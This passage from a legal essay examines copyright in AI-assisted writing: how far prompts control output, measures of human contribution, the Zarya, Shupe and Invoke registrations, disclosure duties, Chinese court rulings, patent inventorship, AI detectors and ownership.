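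Both studies used short requests, which let a model default to its usual patterns. Their results are weak evidence about a prompt as long as the one in version 2 of the ferry story.

### How far a prompt steers the result

The experiment by Haase and colleagues bears more directly on the Office's view that a user who revises a prompt is only rolling the dice again. They asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times on each model. Some versions gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas, while others only changed the phrasing or added spelling mistakes. An automated system scored the answers for originality.

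The choice of prompt explained 36 per cent of the variation in originality, the choice of model 41 per cent, and chance differences between runs of the same prompt on the same model about 11 per cent. The rest came from particular prompts suiting particular models. Changing the prompt therefore explained more than three times as much variation as rerunning the same one, which counts against the Office's comparison of changing a prompt to rolling the dice again.

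By contrast, the prompt explained only 4 per cent of the variation in the number of ideas, and chance explained 34 per cent. The prompts were not meant to change the number of ideas, so this isn't a failure to follow instructions.

Even the originality result shows that the prompt influenced the quality of the ideas, not their content. A user who tells a model to be more original can expect better ideas without having thought of any of them. The choice of model also affected how often the wording repeated. GPT-5.1 almost never repeated an idea in the same words, whereas Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64 per cent of its outputs. A writer who switched from GPT-5.1 to Gemma would see far more repetition without gaining any control over the text.

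### Measuring the person's share

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to calculate how much of a text comes from the prompt. They use information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948. In this theory, an unlikely text contains more information than a predictable one. If x is the prompt and y is the output, the calculation goes as follows:

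1. Multiply together the probabilities of all the tokens in y, as the model would estimate them without a prompt. This gives p(y), and the total information in the text is I(y) = −log p(y).
2. Do the same with the prompt in place. This gives p(y | x), and the information that the prompt leaves unexplained is I(y | x) = −log p(y | x).
3. Subtract to find the information that the prompt accounts for: I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x).
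4. Divide by the total to find the human contribution: φ = I(x; y) ÷ I(y).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. Suppose that three versions of the ferry story end with the same 600 words, and that those words contain 2,000 bits. A model with no prompt would then be as likely to write them as a coin would be to land heads 2,000 times in a row. All the figures in this table are invented:

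| Version of the story | Bits left unexplained, I(y \| x) | Bits from the person, I(x; y) | Human share, φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one-line prompt | 1,940 | 60 | 3% |
| 2: long prompt and forty corrections | 1,300 | 700 | 35% |
| 3: the writer's own draft, polished by the model | 200 | 1,800 | 90% |

The formula doesn't cover version 4, because it counts only what the writer put in before the model generated the story, and this writer changed the story afterward. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such editing and selection could matter for copyright.

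They tested the formula on news articles, poems and abstracts of papers and patents, using 2,000 of each. Models produced new texts from progressively less human material: a full text to polish, then a summary, a title and, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. The measured share generally fell as the material shrank, as it should with a sensible measure. In real ChatGPT conversations, one editing request scored 92.86 per cent and one creative-writing request 16.14 per cent.

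The researchers also had three people compare 1,500 pairs of examples and say which contained more human contribution. The formula agreed with them 95.93 per cent of the time. But the instructions had already defined human contribution as the ratio that the formula calculates, and the researchers left out pairs whose scores were close, both of which made agreement more likely. The result shows that people can apply the definition without calculating the ratio, but not that they, or a judge, would have chosen that definition.

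### What the formula leaves out

Suppose someone asks a model for an alphabetical list of the fifty US states. Once the model has written "Alabama, Alaska, Arizona", it can predict the rest even without the prompt, so the list contains little information for its length. If the list contains 40 bits and the prompt accounts for 39 of them, the human share is 97.5 per cent, far higher than for version 2 of the ferry story. Yet the prompt expresses nothing, and the list is no more original than the telephone directory in *Feist*.

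The formula can also give a low score to a real author. If a writer adds one paragraph of her own to a fifty-page report that a model wrote, her share is tiny, but she still owns copyright in the paragraph. Copyright depends on which parts a person originated, and a percentage for the whole text doesn't identify them. The formula doesn't separate ideas from expression either, because a detailed plot and a finished sentence both make the output easier to predict.

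Temperature causes another difficulty. Xie and colleagues found that a higher temperature generally lowered the human share for the same input. They think this is right because more random output depends less on the prompt. But at temperature zero, the model always gives the same reply to a given prompt. If the calculation uses the temperature-adjusted probabilities, I(y | x) is therefore zero, and the writer of version 1 gets a share of 100 per cent for a one-line prompt. That line doesn't contain enough information to specify 600 words, so part of the share credited to the writer comes from the model's preferences.

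Xie and colleagues warn against equating information with creativity or originality. The formula is more useful for showing that a prompt did not determine a story's wording. If the story remains very unlikely even when the model is given the prompt, many other stories would have satisfied the same prompt.

### Revising a text step by step

A model can revise a story while leaving most of it unchanged, as newer image models can with a picture. The U.S. Copyright Office left those image models out of its argument against Allen. But the model usually generated the unchanged words in an earlier draft. The writer controls what changes, and the amount of control depends on the instruction. "Replace 'sad' with 'unmoored'" specifies the change exactly, "Cut the dog" leaves a few gaps for the model to close, and "Make the second paragraph colder" could produce hundreds of different paragraphs.

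Xie and colleagues tested repeated revision on 1,000 news articles. When they asked the model to add details, the estimated human share usually fell because the model supplied most of the new material. Correcting grammar barely changed the share, and correcting made-up facts often raised it.

For this test the researchers used a second version of their method, which estimates from the finished text alone the smallest share a person must have supplied. It gives only a minimum, because a person could have dictated the whole text and asked a model to repeat it. The researchers also used standard revision requests that they had written themselves, so the results are weak evidence about a writer with a clear idea of the story. The results do show that a long conversation doesn't necessarily contain more human input than a short one.

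### Evidence that could change the conclusion

The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology generally available in January 2025. Gans, one of the economists who had advised the Office, objected almost immediately. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, he argues that the Office neglected what current and future AI systems do.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies to such criticism partly by noting that even experts struggle to explain or predict a model's behavior. But a court could test a prompt without explaining the model, by changing the prompt and seeing how the output changes.

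Suppose the long prompt for version 2 has the pilot drop her keys into the water in the final scene. In a hundred runs, the keys appear in 98 stories and gulls appear in 90. When the writer removes the sentence about the keys, they appear in only one story out of a hundred, while the gulls still appear in 88. If the writer changes the keys to a cap, the pilot drops a cap and the rest of the plot stays the same. Given results like these invented ones, a court could conclude that the writer controlled the keys and the model supplied the gulls. The river would fail this test because the models produced it even though the prompt didn't mention a river.

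This would be good evidence against the Office's claim that prompts don't control how an idea appears in the output, at least for characters and scenes. The court would still have to decide whether a pilot dropping her keys is an idea or part of a plot detailed enough to count as expression.

Similar evidence about the wording is much less likely, however good the models become. In information theory, a message can't contribute more information than it contains. A prompt that fixed every word of an unpredictable story would need to contain nearly as much information as the story, so its writer would have done most of the writing. The Motion Picture Association expected something like this when it told the U.S. Copyright Office that future prompts might themselves supply the substantive content of the output. The Office could protect that content under its existing rule for expressive inputs,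 without changing its view of prompts that leave the wording to the model.

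## Whether choosing, arranging and editing count

A writer whose prompts did not determine the wording of a text may still have a claim because of what they did with the output. The US Copyright Office gives no copyright for merely keeping an output as it stands, but creatively arranging several outputs into a larger work, or creatively rewriting what the model produced, can earn a limited one.

### Keeping an output

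Some commenters on the U.S. Copyright Office's AI study argued that users become authors by deciding which output to accept. The Office calls this argument "authorship by adoption" and traces it to a dispute over engravings. A Christian publishers' association compared such a user to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until the picture matches the one in their mind. The Authors Guild thought a roulette wheel was a better comparison.

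In *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (1951), the defendants had copied mezzotint engravings of old public-domain paintings. They argued that the engravings were only reproductions and so could not have their own copyright. Judge Frank disagreed. An author needs to contribute only something more than a "merely trivial" variation, and an engraver does this by working out which lines and dots will reproduce a painter's light and shade.

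Frank added that the copyrights would be valid even if the engravers had departed from the paintings by accident, for example because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder. Allen relies on this remark because Frank wrote that the author of such a variation "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote, Frank retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam around a horse's mouth right, threw a sponge at the painting in a rage, and produced the effect he wanted. Another footnote mentions inadvertent errors in a translation, which is the closest he came to discussing an accident in a text.

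The passage is weak authority because Frank didn't need it to decide the case. There was evidence that the engravers had never meant to imitate the paintings, and in 1995 another court described his remark as dictum. The U.S. Copyright Office also reads the passage as covering only a person's own accidents, so that nobody can adopt what something else produced. Allen conceded that picking up one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

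The Office's reading is better. A translator who makes a slip still wrote the sentence, which isn't true of someone who prompts a language model for one. Plutarch's painter is a harder example because he had about as little control over the foam as a prompter has over a paragraph, but he had painted the rest of the horse himself. He is like a novelist who lets a model supply one surprising image in a story she otherwise wrote herself. She owns the story whether or not she owns the image.

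The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo object that treating adoption alone as authorship would credit the wrong person and give people rights in ideas. Suppose a writer generates ten ferry stories, and a friend reads them and says the seventh is the best. If recognizing a good text were authorship, the friend would have at least as strong a claim as the writer. Supporters could answer that the adopter must also have written the prompt, but then the claim would depend mainly on the prompt.

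Choosing is more likely to count as authorship when a person chooses many things. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements, because choosing so few shows too little creativity. Picking one story out of ten shows even less. A person who picks forty out of a thousand and decides their order is doing what an anthology editor does. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, notes that the editor can have copyright in the order without owning any of the stories.

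### Zarya of the Dawn

Kris Kashtanova wrote the words of *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic book, and made the pictures with Midjourney by trial and error, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". Kashtanova then chose among the pictures and laid them out with the text, panel by panel. The Copyright Office registered the book on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). When the Office learned that Kashtanova had used Midjourney, it began proceedings to cancel the registration.

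Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* summarizes the two arguments Kashtanova's lawyer made. The first was that Kashtanova was the author of the pictures because Midjourney was merely a tool. The second was that, even if the Office rejected the first, Kashtanova had at least selected and arranged the book's text and images. In February 2023 the Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second.

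The replacement registration covers the text and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text with the AI-generated artwork, as Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* records. It does not cover the pictures. Kashtanova can therefore object if somebody reprints a page of the comic, but in the Office's view anyone may copy a single portrait of Zarya and print it on a T-shirt.

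### Elisa Shupe's novel

Unlike *Zarya*, which combined a person's words with AI-generated images, Elisa Shupe's novel contained AI-generated text. Shupe, a US Army veteran, used ChatGPT extensively to write *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, which draws on her own life. She self-published it under the name Ellen Rae and applied for registration on 10 October 2023. The Office refused a week later.

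A WIRED report of April 2024, reposted as *Author Granted Copyright Over Book With AI Generated Text With a Twist*, describes Shupe's appeal. She has several disabilities that make writing difficult, and her lawyers at Brooklyn Law School compared ChatGPT to a prosthetic leg. They also argued that she compiled the book by selecting and organizing pieces of generated text. They sent the Office a log of her prompts and a comparison of the raw output with the finished novel.

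The Office did not respond to the disability argument, but it accepted the other argument. In its notice, it treated Shupe as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". The registration does not make her the author of the novel's sentences or paragraphs. The law professor Matthew Sag compared it to the copyright in "an anthology of poetry that you didn't write".

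Shupe did more than the editor of an anthology, who doesn't normally rewrite the poems. She had changed almost every line. For instance, where ChatGPT gave a character named Mark "a complex mix of concern and annoyance evident in his gaze", Shupe wrote, "Mark studied her, his gaze reflecting both worry and irritation." The WIRED report doesn't mention any ruling on whether such changes were creative enough to protect. Copyright exists without registration, so she could still argue that some of the rewritten sentences are hers. But she would have to do so without the presumption of validity that a registration gives to the material it covers.

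### Thirty-five changes in ten minutes

In *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, the reasoning extended to the parts of a single picture. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, started with a prompt for fractured glass, faces in the facets and spaghetti-noodle hair. He generated three images and chose one. He then used inpainting, which regenerates only a selected part of an image, more than 35 times in ten minutes. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) lists a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and the melting cheese among the additions.

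The Office refused to register the picture in August 2024 for lack of human authorship. Invoke sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of Keirsey at work, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. Invoke (2025) says it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, "but not the individual AI-generated inpainted segments". The registration therefore protects the decision to put melting cheese on this head, among these other features, but not the drawing of the cheese.

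Patry, a copyright lawyer, thought the edits were slight and attributed the Office's reversal to Invoke's ability to show the choices behind them. Invoke sells the software that recorded those choices and said it wanted to find the "floor" for protection, so the registration was partly an advertisement. The registration is also only an administrative decision, made after the Office had first refused the same picture, and no court has considered whether ten minutes of inpainting is enough.

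In *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025), a post on his blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the law professor Edward Lee welcomes the registration but objects to the Copyright Office's distinction between inpainting and ordinary prompts, since inpainting also uses prompts. He would ask only whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means.

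Lee is right that the software a person uses shouldn't decide the question, but how much the person specified does matter. Keirsey chose where each addition went. A writer who asks for a memory of the pilot's father in the third paragraph has also chosen a place, and so has begun to arrange the text, while one who asks the model to "add more about her family" has left that choice to the model.

### When an arrangement is creative

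An arrangement must itself be creative. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board quotes *Feist* for the point that some ways of arranging unprotected material qualify for copyright and others do not. Putting ten generated diary entries in date order, or a ferry's departure before its arrival, would very likely fail, as Rural's alphabetical order did in *Feist*, because almost anyone would do the same.

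The size of the pieces also matters. A person who puts six generated chapters in order makes only a few choices, while someone who builds a page from single sentences taken from fifty outputs makes far more. Someone who picks each word separately is writing, though no fixed point separates arranging from writing. The smaller the pieces, the more of the wording someone copies when they copy the arrangement.

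Cutting can work the same way. A writer who reduces a model's 3,000-word draft to 600 words, sentence by sentence, has selected from many elements, even if they add no words of their own. If the writer asks the model to shorten the draft, the model makes the selection.

### When a change is creative enough

The Office applies the ordinary standard of originality to edits, and Frank's test in *Alfred Bell* is a useful guide to it. Correcting a comma or replacing "sad" with "unhappy" is trivial. Replacing a sentence with one of the writer's own normally is not, even if the new sentence is bad, because Frank required only that an addition be the author's own, "no matter how poor artistically".

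Kashtanova had retouched some of the *Zarya* pictures in Photoshop, altering mouths, shading and age lines. According to *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art*, the Office considered these edits insufficient. In its brief against Allen, the Office says that edits to individual images "could provide human authorship" and that the new registration would not exclude them. The two accounts are consistent if the Office thought these particular edits were too slight or too poorly documented, but did not object to edits in general.

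Shupe's line about Mark falls somewhere in between. "Worry and irritation" means the same as "concern and annoyance", but the sentence is shorter and has a different rhythm. A court might reasonably call one such change trivial and still find originality in thousands of them across a novel. That would help Shupe much more against someone who copied the whole book than against someone who copied a page.

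### Why the rest stays free

Editing a text does not give the editor rights in the words they leave unchanged. The U.S. Copyright Office's brief gives the example of a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a novel that is out of copyright. The publisher owns the additions, but anyone can still reprint the novel. Otherwise, someone could change a few words of a public domain text and stop others from using it. South Korean guidance applies the same limit to AI output. Copyright covers only the parts a person changed, although a creative rearrangement can qualify as a compilation.

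The rule also benefits writers. Copyright covers a film with AI-generated special effects as a whole, even if it does not cover the effects alone. Likewise, a novelist who lets a model write the text of one letter in a 300-page book still has copyright in the rest of the book, but not in the letter.

Unlike an old novel, a model's first draft usually exists only in the writer's chat history. A copier who wants the unprotected words therefore has to take them from the published version, which does not distinguish them from the writer's own. The defendants in *Alfred Bell*, by contrast, could have gone back to the original paintings, and Frank quoted an earlier opinion by Judge Learned Hand, who saw no reason to excuse a copier from doing so.

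### What thin protection is worth

Shupe's registration would help her most if someone uploaded her whole novel under another name, and her legal team thought it would give her peace of mind about that kind of copying. It would not stop someone from rearranging her paragraphs into a different book. Erica Van Loon, another intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine narrower protection.

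A copier is more likely to have a model paraphrase the whole novel in its existing order, which is easier than rearranging it paragraph by paragraph. Whether the paraphrase would infringe is less clear. Shupe could argue that the copier had kept her arrangement. The copier could answer that her copyright covers an arrangement of particular passages, none of which appear in the paraphrase. The copier's argument seems stronger, unless the order of events is distinctive enough to count as expression and Shupe can show that she devised it.

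In a lawsuit, the judge must set aside what the model wrote and decide whether the defendant copied enough of the rest to infringe. That may be impossible to do reliably. The publishing journalist Jane Friedman quotes the Authors Guild's warning that there is no good way to tell human from AI-generated text "on a word-by-word or sentence-by-sentence basis", and that authors may forget which sentences were theirs, or die without leaving records.

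The same uncertainty can protect a writer outside court. A cautious publisher who can't tell which sentences are free to copy may use none of the text or pay for permission. A writer who edits heavily and says little about it therefore gets some practical protection for words they don't own. Shupe gets less of this protection because the public record of her registration describes her text as AI-generated.

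### What a copier may take from version 4

In version 4 of the ferry story, the writer rewrote a third of the model's 600 words by hand and reordered the rest. Suppose the model's draft had six paragraphs of equal length and ran from dawn to dusk. The writer rewrote two and put the other four in reverse order, so that the ferry docks before it sails.

Anyone may copy one of the four untouched paragraphs word for word into a novel and sell the novel, even if they found the paragraph in the writer's published story. Feist was likewise free to take its listings from Rural's directory.

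A rewritten paragraph is different. Suppose the model wrote, "She felt sad as the harbour lights faded," and the writer changed it to, "She counted the harbour lights twice, the way she used to count her children on the beach." A copier may write about a pilot who watches the lights and feels a loss, because that is an idea, and may reuse any of the model's phrases that survive elsewhere in the paragraph. They may not copy the sentence about the children, even with a word or two changed. A court might find one copied sentence too little to act on, but probably not the whole paragraph.

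A website that reposts all six paragraphs in order copies both the two rewritten paragraphs and the arrangement, so the writer has a good claim against it. If the website first replaces the two rewritten paragraphs with its own, the writer can claim only the order of the other four. The writer would probably lose, because four pieces are barely more than the two or three that the Office considers too few, and telling a story backwards is a familiar device. Someone who drops the rewritten paragraphs and puts the rest back in order from dawn to dusk has only part of the model's draft and does not infringe the writer's copyright, though they would first have to work out which paragraphs the writer had rewritten.

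## How human contribution is disclosed and proved

An examiner at the US Copyright Office can't tell from the finished story which sentences the writer wrote, and neither can someone who wants to copy only the parts of version 4 that copyright doesn't protect. The Office therefore relies on applicants to say whether a work contains AI-generated material, and a court may later demand proof.

### What an applicant must disclose

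Copyright applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than *de minimis* (minimal). Under the test in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), a webinar transcript, the applicant imagines that a person had made the material. If it would then be creative enough under *Feist* for copyright on its own, the applicant must disclose it.

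Since *Feist* set a low standard, even small contributions by AI can require disclosure. In one of the officials' hypothetical examples, a children's author gets stuck on his rhyming couplets and has AI write two lines to match his own, six or seven times in the book, and he has to disclose those lines. A publisher who uses AI to check a textbook's grammar and generate its table of contents doesn't have to disclose it, and neither does a novelist who asks AI for plot ideas and sample dialogue but writes every word of the book herself. The officials declined to say how many words of AI text would require disclosure.

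A writer can sometimes avoid the question by registering their own work before using a model on it. The Office recommends this to someone who writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English, since the earlier registration is enough to sue anyone who copies the translation. The writer of version 3 could do the same with the draft of the ferry story, and the Office would then have a copy of what the writer wrote without help.

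### Filling in the form

The writer of version 4 has to disclose, because two thirds of the story is still the model's. The application would go roughly like this:

1. On the page about authors, the writer gives their own name and not the model's. They tick the box for text and add a short description, such as "revisions and modifications to AI generated text".
2. On a page headed "Limitation of Claim", under "Material Excluded", they enter "some text generated by AI". This is the disclaimer.
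3. Beside it, under "New Material Included", they tick the box for text and describe their own changes again.
4. They upload the whole story, including the sentences they have disclaimed.

To also claim the new order of the paragraphs, the writer would add a line about the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the human and AI-generated text. Under U.S. Copyright Office guidance, applicants who don't know what to write can just state that the work contains AI-generated material, and an examiner will contact them.

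An examiner who needs more information writes to the applicant. Jason Allen's examiner asked how he had used Midjourney and what his exact prompts were. Allen refused to reveal the prompts. The examiner then asked for the unedited Midjourney image and a description of Allen's later edits.

The U.S. Copyright Office bases the disclaimer on section 409 of the Copyright Act, which lets it ask for any information bearing on the "existence, ownership, or duration of the copyright". The Office had long required applicants to exclude other material they can't claim, such as text in the public domain. Its forms had spaces for separating new material from old as early as 1909.

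The Copyright Office tells the Colorado court that disclaimers create a "meaningful, accurate record" of what the author contributed. This overstates how much a disclaimer records. "Some text generated by AI" would describe a 300-page novel whether a model wrote one letter of it or all but one. The officials in the webinar made a weaker claim, comparing the disclaimer to a flag on the registration, and promised never to ask for a spreadsheet of every use of AI. This saves applicants a lot of work, but it leaves a court to find out which sentences AI generated.

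### What the certificate is worth

If the Office approves the claim, it issues a certificate. In a lawsuit, the certificate generally creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, that the named author created the material claimed and that the claimant owns it. The defendant then has to produce evidence to the contrary.

The presumption doesn't extend to the sentences the writer disclaimed. The officials say it doesn't protect undisclosed AI-generated sentences either, so a registration can remain valid even though its owner can't sue over part of the text. But a defendant who doesn't suspect that a model wrote those sentences has little reason to challenge them.

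### When the applicant conceals it

An applicant who mistakenly failed to disclose AI-generated material can correct the record by contacting the Copyright Office while the application is pending, or by filing a supplementary registration that disclaims that material if the work is already registered. The Office may cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant omitted essential information, as it did with *Zarya of the Dawn* after Kris Kashtanova announced the registration on social media.

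A defendant can also challenge the registration in court under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act. The judge may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused to register the work had it known the truth.

The first condition, that the applicant knew of the inaccuracy, is hard to prove. U.S. Copyright Office officials explained that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Unicolors v. H&M*, an inaccurate certificate still supports a lawsuit unless the applicant actually knew of the inaccuracy. A mistake about the law can excuse an applicant, as can a mistake about the facts. The officials therefore thought that someone who failed to disclose AI before the guidance of 16 March 2023 had probably not done so knowingly. For later applications, a court would have to decide whether the applicant knew about the duty to disclose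 or was wilfully blind to it.

This protects the writer who honestly believes that a model's polishing was too slight to mention. Robert Kasunic, who directs the Office's registration policy, was asked at the webinar about a storyline suggested by AI. He said that a sufficiently general storyline was only an idea, but he declined to say where an idea ends, because Judge Learned Hand had written that nobody ever could. A court would therefore hesitate to find that a novelist who didn't disclose such a storyline knew it was more than an idea.

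The second condition is easy to meet for version 1, since the Office would have refused a story that a model wrote from a one-line prompt. It is harder to meet for version 4, because the writer could argue that the Office would have asked only for a disclaimer and then registered the story. A defendant could answer that the Office refuses applications that claim too much, as it did with Allen's. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. That case didn't involve AI, but it supports the defendant's argument.

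If the writer of version 4 lost the registration, they would still keep the copyright in the rewritten paragraphs, because copyright exists without registration. But they would normally need a valid registration before they could sue, and by then they would have told a judge something untrue about how they wrote the story.

### Two Chinese claimants without records

Registration is voluntary in China, and a person who claims copyright in AI-generated work has to prove their creative contribution. Two claimants failed to do this in 2025.

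One plaintiff had posted three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs online, along with the Midjourney prompt she had used. A furniture business approached her about making the chairs, but the talks failed. The defendants then put a similar prompt into Midjourney, modified the results and sold chairs based on them. She sued for 200,000 yuan. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the court in Zhangjiagang dismissed her claim in March, and that she lost on appeal. She had tried to generate the pictures again with almost the same prompt, but got noticeably different chairs.

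The second claimant, Zhou, claimed to have made a picture of a crystal cat pendant while working with a Beijing technology company, which then used it in promotions. The company replied that both sides had chosen the material and the prompts. Zhou had no records from the time and instead offered a recreation made during the lawsuit, using the software's own description of the finished picture. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, the Beijing Internet Court found the recreation insufficient because it did not reproduce the original prompts. An appeal court upheld the ruling.

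The Beijing court was right to reject the recreation as proof of human contribution, because a person could give any published story to a chatbot, ask for a prompt that might have produced it, and present that prompt as their own work. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* reports that the court found the recreation neither consistent nor comparable with the original process.

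Li, who won in the same court in 2023, had better evidence. *AI-generated Content* (Zhang and Li, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to the video Li submitted, which showed the prompts and parameters changing and ended with the disputed picture. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the court also watched the software run and saw that changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture.

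The claimant in the butterfly chair case might have lost even with better records. The prompt she posted was a short list of features, such as "jelly texture" and a light background, and Technology's Legal Edge stresses that she kept what Midjourney returned without refining it. A complete log would have shown the same thing. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held that unstructured, list-like prompts were only ideas, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

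Judges should also be careful about treating a failed reproduction as evidence against the claimant, because whether a person can reproduce an output depends partly on the software. Li used a program that let him set its parameters, whereas a chatbot may give a different story each time, and its maker may have withdrawn the model before the trial. A successful reproduction shows that the record is genuine, but it doesn't show that the person determined the result.

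Other Chinese courts are likely to ask for similar evidence. According to *Guangdong court sets standards for AI copyright*, the high court of Guangdong province has told its judges to examine evidence about AI-generated content rigorously. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first rules for AI disputes, which cover intellectual property among other subjects, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

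### Patents: a question for the lawsuit

The USPTO generally presumes that a patent application names the right inventors, so inventorship mostly comes up when the patent owner sues a competitor. The competitor then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the names are wrong, a higher standard than in most civil disputes.

A patent owner also can't solve the problem by disclaiming what the model contributed. A novelist can disclaim the model's sentences and keep the copyright in her own, but if the spiral groove in a self-closing hinge came from a model, an engineer who disclaims the groove has no invention left to patent.

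Because conception happens in the mind, courts look for evidence from the time of conception that supports the inventor's account. The USPTO's 2025 guidance says that someone who can't describe the invention in detail has no objective way to prove later that they had the complete idea. Burroughs Wellcome had its draft patent application for AZT as evidence. The engineer would want similar evidence, such as a dated notebook page showing the groove.

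Her chat log supports her claim to be the inventor if her first message describes the groove. If in that message she asked only for a hinge that shuts by itself, and the groove first appears in the reply, the log is the competitor's best evidence, at least if a court decides that an inventor must have come up with the idea and not merely understood it.

### Which records help

Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the cat pendant ruling, advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, intermediate versions, and records of what they selected and changed. For a writer, the most useful record depends on the claim:

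- For version 3, it is the draft as it stood before the model polished it.
- For version 4, it is the model's unedited story, which a court can compare with the published one. Elisa Shupe's lawyers sent the Copyright Office a comparison like this.
- For version 2, it is the long first prompt, which shows how much of the plot the writer supplied.

A full record of version 1 would show that the writer contributed a subject and a length.

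Version histories can show who entered text or code, but not whether that person wrote it. A word processor can record that somebody typed a paragraph at 10.15, but they may have been copying it from a chatbot in another window. The change histories that programmers keep for their code have the same limitation. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies that use vibe coding are documenting their engineers' contributions because copyright protection is uncertain.

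Records are also easy to fake. Anyone can edit a chat log saved as a text file, and a model can write a convincing set of early drafts in a few minutes. A copy is therefore stronger evidence if someone else has held it since the work was written, such as an editor, the chatbot company or the Copyright Office.

### Why a detector can't settle it

A detector is a program that estimates from the wording of a text whether a model wrote it. Even a fairly accurate detector makes mistakes that matter when somebody's rights depend on the result. A hypothetical detector might catch 95 per cent of machine-written stories and wrongly flag 2 per cent of human ones. If a competition receives 1,000 stories, 100 of them written by models, the detector would flag 95 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900, so humans would have written about one in six of the flagged stories.

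The result would get worse if fewer entrants used AI. If only 10 of the 1,000 stories were machine-written, the detector would flag nine or ten of them and about 20 human-written ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

Even a perfect detector couldn't establish who the author was. It might show that a model had produced every sentence of version 2, which nobody disputes, but it couldn't show whether the writer had planned the plot. If a writer dictated a paragraph and had a model repeat it word for word, the paragraph would still be the writer's own expression. A person who copied out a model's story by hand would gain no right to it by doing so.

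A detector can give someone a reason to ask for drafts, but not every honest writer has them, particularly for something short typed straight into a website. According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing*, the Beijing Internet Court requires platforms that use algorithms to find and remove AI-generated content to give a reasonable explanation for their decisions, especially when users can't reasonably be expected to provide evidence of how they created the content. This is compatible with the ruling against Zhou, because Zhou was asking the court to enforce a right against somebody else, while a platform's user is only answering an accusation.

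### Does the rule reward silence?

A system based on self-reporting arguably penalizes honest people. Shupe disclosed her use of ChatGPT and got a registration that excludes her sentences. A novelist who worked the same way and said nothing would probably get an ordinary certificate for the whole text, with a presumption that she wrote all of it. The Office found out about Allen and Kashtanova because their pictures attracted publicity. It is much less likely to find out about an applicant who submits competent prose and attracts no attention.

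One argument for disclosure is that hiding AI-generated material is dangerous if the work becomes valuable. Finnegan warns that an applicant who doesn't disclose it risks cancellation of the registration, and argues that applicants have several incentives to be truthful. A defendant facing a large claim has a strong reason to demand the author's chat history, and an author who hid the AI's contribution may lose both the registration and the judge's trust. Disclosure takes only one line on a form and leaves the author's own contribution protected.

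Copyright registration has always depended on what applicants say. An examiner can't tell whether a novelist secretly hired a ghostwriter or a programmer copied old code, and nobody takes that as a reason for the Copyright Office to stop asking.

These replies work better for a bestseller than for the ferry story. Most works never reach a court, and a certificate alone can be enough to frighten a small website into taking a text down. Its owner is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out whether a model wrote it. AI also makes the old problem worse, because a ghostwriter costs money and can reveal who wrote the text, while a chatbot costs almost nothing and the only record of the work may be in the applicant's own account.

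The Chinese approach also gives authors who can pass AI text off as their own a reason to keep quiet, because those who admit using AI have to document the process. Requiring drafts from every author would treat them all alike, but it would defeat the claims of honest writers who threw theirs away. A narrower rule would require drafts only when a defendant has specific evidence of AI use, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text. That would catch only writers who failed to delete such evidence before publishing.

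## Who owns the text, and what an owner can do without copyright

Good records can show that a person wrote enough of a text for copyright to protect it, but someone else may own that copyright, such as an employer or a client who bought the rights. If nobody wrote enough, there is usually no copyright, and anyone who wants to make money from the text has to rely on contracts or secrecy. This matters most for computer code, because models now write much of it and software licences depend on copyright.

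### The user, the employer and the co-author

Suppose the writer of version 4, who rewrote a third of the model's ferry story by hand, works in a ferry company's marketing department and did the rewrite for the company magazine. The company owns the copyright in the rewritten paragraphs because they are a work made for hire. If a deckhand had written the same version at home for fun, the deckhand would own that copyright.

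Using an office chatbot account wouldn't by itself give the company the deckhand's copyright, but it might give the company control of the chat log, which is evidence of which sentences the deckhand wrote. The *Terms of Use* (2026) allow OpenAI to add an account opened with a work email address to the employer's business account. The employer's administrator can then read the conversations and cut off the deckhand's access to them.

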